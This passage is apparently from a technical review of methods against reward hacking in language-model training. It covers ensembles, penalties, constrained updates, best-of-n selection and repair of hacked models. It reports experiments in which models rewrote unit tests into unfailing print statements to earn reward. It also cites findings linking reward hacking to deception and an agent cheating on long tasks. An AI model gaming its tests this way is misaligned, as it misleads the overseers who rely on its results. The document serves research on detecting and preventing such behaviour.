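An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and combines their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five with both best-of-n and PPO. They compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

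The choice matters when only one member gives the hack a low score. Suppose that in the four-answer example all five members score C at 2, while four score D at 4 and one scores it at 0.

| Combined score | C | D | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3.2 | D |
| Median | 2 | 4 | D |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 1.92 | C |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 2 | 1.6 | C |
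| Lowest | 2 | 0 | C |

If all five members give D a score of 4, every rule gives it 4, and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model.

The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 44-million-parameter proxies, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With best-of-n, using the lowest proxy score or the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation up to the largest pool tested (n = 12,500 answers). Using the mean did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three rules improved final gold reward over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These gains were measured at n = 12,500 and would probably be smaller against a single proxy with a well-chosen n.

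With PPO, the same two rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, and performance fell significantly.

Training was probably harder to protect partly because it moved much further from the base model. Most PPO runs stayed under 150 nats, while best-of-n with 12,500 draws corresponds to 8.4. The figures are calculated differently, but the gap is so large that best-of-n would need about 10^65 draws to reach 150 nats. The further training moves from the base model, the more likely it is to find outputs that all five members overrate.

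In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 770 million parameters, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining seed gave each other's choices much higher scores. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

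An ensemble therefore needs separately pretrained members to catch many of these errors, and pretraining takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which takes less compute but produces a less diverse ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than those with different fine-tuning seeds, and that both outperformed single reward models.

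Neither kind stopped reward hacking completely. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. In each case, every member of the ensemble had the same bias, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging, as they do with pools of language models. Averaging five members cuts the standard deviation of the error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8.

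The two studies disagree about the lowest-score rule, which worked well for Coste and colleagues but did worse than the alternatives for Eisenstein and colleagues. The absolute level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, and this can affect the lowest-score rule in particular. If one member's scores were all ten points lower than the others', that member would always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would be no different from using it alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero.

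Defences applied during training need the extra reward models only during training, but best-of-n runs them on every request. In the earlier example of 64 answers and a reward model one-eighth the size of the language model, a request took about 72 times as much arithmetic as generating a single answer. With five reward models it would take 104 times as much. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, including several output layers on one shared network and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. An averaged model is as fast as a single one. But the more the reward models share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

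### Better reward models

A reward model with fewer faults helps both approaches. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model turns its internal features into a score. An ordinary reward model multiplies each feature by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. Their model, BNRM, keeps features and weights non-negative, pushes most of them towards zero, and treats both as uncertain quantities. This is meant to make the score depend on a few meaningful features instead of many that are only correlated with preferred answers.

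The BNRM paper measures length bias on a test set in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for BNRM. The paper also reports that in a best-of-n test, the ordinary model led to reward hacking as selection got stronger, while BNRM's scores stayed in line with the gold reward.

The evidence from training is weaker. After PPO with BNRM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its untuned version on 50% of Arena-Hard prompts and lost on 22%, as judged by GPT-4.1. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and on average preferred the tuned model in 51% and the untuned one in 31%. Both comparisons were against the untuned model, so they show that training helped, but not that BNRM was better for training than an ordinary reward model.

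The paper also claims large gains on eight standard benchmarks, but errors in its averages inflate them. It gives the untuned Llama model's average as 62.8%, although the eight scores listed average 67.5%. The gain from training is therefore 7.5 points, not 12.2. Most of it comes from TriviaQA and Race, and the other six benchmarks improved by 0.6 points on average. For the second model in the test, the correct gain is 0.2 points, not 6.6. The training data contained no special trivia material, so the 39-point gain on TriviaQA is hard to explain as new knowledge and may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers.

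### Penalties on distance from the base model

The KL penalty is the oldest training-time defence. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied its weight, a heavier penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

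Stopping earlier still helps if training would otherwise go too far, and the penalty helped Coste and colleagues in this way. But the operator has to choose the penalty's weight, and testing each weight takes a new training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model for every value they tried. With soft best-of-n, an operator can test every value of β on the same set of scored answers.

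A chi-squared penalty can also be applied during training, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed for reinforcement learning in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Huang and colleagues' lower bound on the true reward holds for any distribution over answers, so penalising the coverage coefficient κ raises the bound in training as well as in selection. But estimates of κ from a modest sample can be inaccurate, because κ depends heavily on the rare answers whose probability has grown the most.

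Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, object that a strong penalty can stop a model from learning much beyond its starting point. They limit the direction of each change to the model instead of its total distance from that starting point.

### Constraining the direction of training

Their method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. They then use singular value decomposition to break the resulting change in each weight matrix into component directions, ranked by size. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along the top K directions. The idea is that changes needed for honest problem-solving lie mostly in these directions, while learning to cheat requires others.

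The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a loophole in the prompts that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The table gives the true reward, measured with the loophole removed.

| Training method | Highest | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
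| Top direction only (K = 1) | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached 0.505 before it collapsed. An operator who stopped it at the right moment would therefore get most of the benefit, but would need true rewards to find that moment. The constraint makes the timing less critical but requires clean training data.

The constraint may only delay the collapse. Deng and colleagues say that the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 remained free of hacking until step 200. Two passes through the data take about 190 steps, based on the batch sizes they list, so the last column ends just before step 200. With K = 1, the proxy reward was still below the level associated with hacking at step 400. The paper is a preliminary workshop study of one small model and one loophole.

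### Penalising signs of shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) looks for signs of cheating inside the model. Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems with a reward for passing the tests. The models had permission to rewrite the tests, though nothing in the prompt suggested doing so.

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both tried to cheat by rewriting the tests from the first step, but failed because their own programs could not pass the new tests. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned more reward, Llama-3.2-3B still returned to cheating but Phi-4-mini did not.

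To detect cheating, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. The average difference between the model's internal features for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. An attempt's shortcut score is how strongly its features point in that direction. Wu and Tang say they take these features from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every attempt at a problem the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the attempt.

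The method standardises the scores within each group of attempts at the same problem. If an attempt's standardised score z is above zero, its reward is multiplied by

1 − α σ(z),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry loss. At the chosen α of 2, this factor is negative for every z above zero, so the method punishes a successful attempt with an above-average shortcut score. At α = 1 the factor is always positive, and cheating still earns something. This probably explains why the cheating rate for Phi-4-mini was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

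The table shows the percentage of test problems each trained model cheated on when it could, and the percentage it solved when it could not cheat.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini, cheated | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheated | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite tests, no defence | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed while sampling | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
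| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Could not rewrite tests, no defence | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The shortcut score worked best of the three defences, though the judge came fairly close without access to the model's internals. Removing permission to edit the tests worked better than all three. Wu and Tang agree that this is usually simpler, but their method is meant for loopholes that nobody has noticed.

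Wu and Tang conclude that intervening in training is more robust than intervening at generation time. Their generation-time method edits the model's internal features while the model writes its training attempts. Because the method doesn't choose between answers, as reweighting does, its poor result is weak evidence of how well reweighting works.

### Undoing a mistake, and paying for each answer

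If an operator discovers that a reward model is faulty, setting β to 0 or n to 1 restores the base model's behaviour on the next request. With a trained model, the operator can go back to an earlier saved version, but this also discards everything useful the model learned afterwards. Even slightly weakening the effect of training usually means training again.

Reweighting gains this flexibility by using extra compute on every request, and the total soon exceeds what a small training run uses. Wu and Tang's runs generated 256 attempts in each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in total. Best-of-64 generates 63 more answers per request than a trained model does, so its extra answers exceed that total after about 813 requests. Even if updating the parameters made training take ten times as much compute as generation alone, reweighting would overtake it after about 8,100 requests.

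Very large pools of answers are impractical outside research. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of A100 GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 42 minutes per prompt, with a language model of only 1.4 billion parameters.

*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) identifies repeated calls to a reward model as the main source of inefficiency in inference-time methods. Its method replaces the reward model with a small draft model that reflects human preferences. This reduces the compute needed per answer, but the preferences are now in the draft model's parameters, and adjusting those is harder than changing β.

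### Reaching answers the base model rarely writes

If the base model gives a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns one at most 64 times in a million. Training can compound small gains. Twenty updates that each double the odds of a correct proof would raise its probability from one in a million to about one in two.

The answer, or a step towards it, still has to appear during training. A run with 51,200 attempts would have only a 5% chance of sampling a particular one-in-a-million answer. Training usually overcomes this by first reinforcing a more common partial success, which makes the next step more likely. Token-by-token reweighting can also build up an unlikely answer in stages, if its scorer gives good partial answers high scores.

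The same process helps training find reward hacks. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the model's early attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and working versions became dominant only after more training. Best-of-n would have returned a successful hack only if the original model had written one within n attempts.

### When cheating becomes a habit

Best-of-n can return cheats as readily as training can reinforce them. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a problem pass by rewriting the tests and the other 95% are honest but fail. Best-of-64 then returns a cheat 96% of the time. But unlike training, it leaves the model unchanged, so 95% of the model's attempts at the next problem will still be honest.

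Training also changes what the model does on other problems. After Phi-4-mini learned to rewrite tests, it solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems when it could not edit the tests, compared with 15.2% when it had been trained without permission to edit them. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it solved 57.3% instead of 68.2%. These losses would remain even if the operator later fixed the original loophole.

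Learning to hack rewards in programming tasks may also lead to broader misalignment, including deceptive behaviour. Wu and Tang cite as evidence *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025. Reweighting cannot cause this change by itself because it never updates the model. This is its clearest safety advantage over training, but it no longer holds if the selected answers later become training data.

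### Training on selected answers

Huang and colleagues list four papers, including one by Gui and colleagues, that distil best-of-n or similar procedures into a model's parameters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that the developers of commercial models such as Llama 2 have also used best-of-n.

Distilling best-of-n into a model is closely related to tilting. Under best-of-n, the proxy reward quantile u has density n u^(n−1), which is proportional to exp((n − 1) log u). Best-of-n is therefore a tilt of strength n − 1 with log u as the reward, and reinforcement learning with that reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1) has the best-of-n distribution as its optimum.

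A perfectly distilled model also reproduces best-of-n's mistakes, and applying best-of-n again increases the danger. The best of 8 answers, each already the best of 8, is the best of 64. In the four-answer example, the expected true reward falls from 0.78 for best-of-8 to 0.47 for best-of-64, which is lower than for a single draw from the base model. An operator who does not know that a model was trained this way could easily over-optimise it.

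### Training for later selection

If a system will use best-of-n, training can take that into account. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) maximise the chance, minus a KL penalty, that the trained model's answer beats the base model's after both go through the same selection procedure. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning can achieve this with a suitably transformed reward.

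The method has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the base model and convert each proxy reward to its quantile u for that prompt.
2. Apply a function to u that suits the selection procedure.
3. Run KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the result as the reward.

With no selection afterwards, the right reward is u. For best-of-N with N draws, the general formula gives a reward proportional to u^(2N−1), plus a constant, as long as the model stays close to the base model. At N = 4, the reward is u⁷, so moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the 100th raises the reward 26 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. Improving a mediocre answer matters little because selection will probably discard it.

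On dialogue and summarisation tasks, this approach improved win rates after selection by 3 to 8% over other training methods. A separate judge determined the wins. Balashankar and colleagues also trained for the opposite case, in which an attacker samples many answers and uses the most harmful one. Training for this case requires a reward that puts more weight on avoiding the worst outputs.

They also report that converting scores to quantiles reduces reward hacking. Quantiles limit the influence of very large scores, but u⁷ gives most of the reward to answers at the top of the proxy's ranking, where hacks like D are. If the proxy is wrong there, training for best-of-n could reinforce the answers that best-of-n already over-selects.

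*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming by training a model to maximise the best reward among several attempts. It found that a continuous reward was crucial. Programming tests usually measure correctness better than a learned preference model, provided the model being trained cannot edit the tests.

### What if the base model already cheats?

Most of the defences in earlier sections keep outputs close to what the base model usually writes, so if that model has learned to cheat, they preserve the cheating. Selection can still help if honest answers are common enough to appear in the sample. At the cheating rates that Wu and Tang measured, getting one honest attempt takes an average of about 5 draws from Llama-3.2-3B and about 1,000 from Phi-4-mini. An honest attempt may also be wrong, and both models had become much worse at solving problems.

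The selection rule must also detect cheating, and the original reward cannot do this because cheats pass the tests. The shortcut score, which Wu and Tang used only in training, could be used instead. It ranked a random cheating attempt above a random honest one 97% of the time. But in a sample of 999 cheats and one honest attempt, about 30 of the cheats would still score as more honest than the honest attempt.

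Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, repair a model after it has learned to hack. They compare the hacked model with its earlier version and work backwards to the reward that would explain the change. Rearranging the tilting formula gives

β r(x,y) = log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + log C,

where π is the hacked model and p is the earlier one. In practice they train a network to tell the two models' answers apart, then use its score as the reconstructed reward. They split this reward into interpretable features and use a few hundred known hacks to identify the features responsible.

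One of the four repairs combines selection with training. It draws several answers from the hacked model and keeps the one with the best reward after penalising the hacking features. It discards that answer if it still shows too much hacking, then fine-tunes the model on the answers that remain. The tests used Llama-2-7B and covered an artificial faulty reward, overlong answers and needless refusals. The repair raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.12 and cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 11.5%. Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty on the hacking features did better, with a true reward of 4.38 and a refusal rate of 8.2%.

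Beigi and colleagues did not report how well the selection step works without fine-tuning, which would be the most direct test of reweighting on a hacked model. Their method also needs the earlier version of the model. An operator who has that version could apply best-of-n to it instead, but would lose any real improvements from the later training.

These are small problems compared with cheating by current agents, which are models that use software to carry out long tasks. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, but such a large difference means that the model cheated on many of the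 long tasks.

Khalaf, Huang, Jinnai, Yu, Wachi and their colleagues ran the main experiments on limiting reward hacking by reweighting, but they all tested single responses from small models rather than agents like this. WebGPT is closer because it browsed the web, but that work dates from 2021 and concerned answer quality rather than learned cheating. *Agentic Monte Carlo* extends the tilting formula to sequences of an agent's states, but any fault in the reward would carry over too.

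Best-of-n is also harder to apply to agents than to written answers, because it assumes that the system can discard the attempts it does not select. An agent's actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, take effect before the attempt is scored. Each attempt would need its own isolated copy of the environment, and the isolation would have to hold against a model that has learned to look for ways around its tests.
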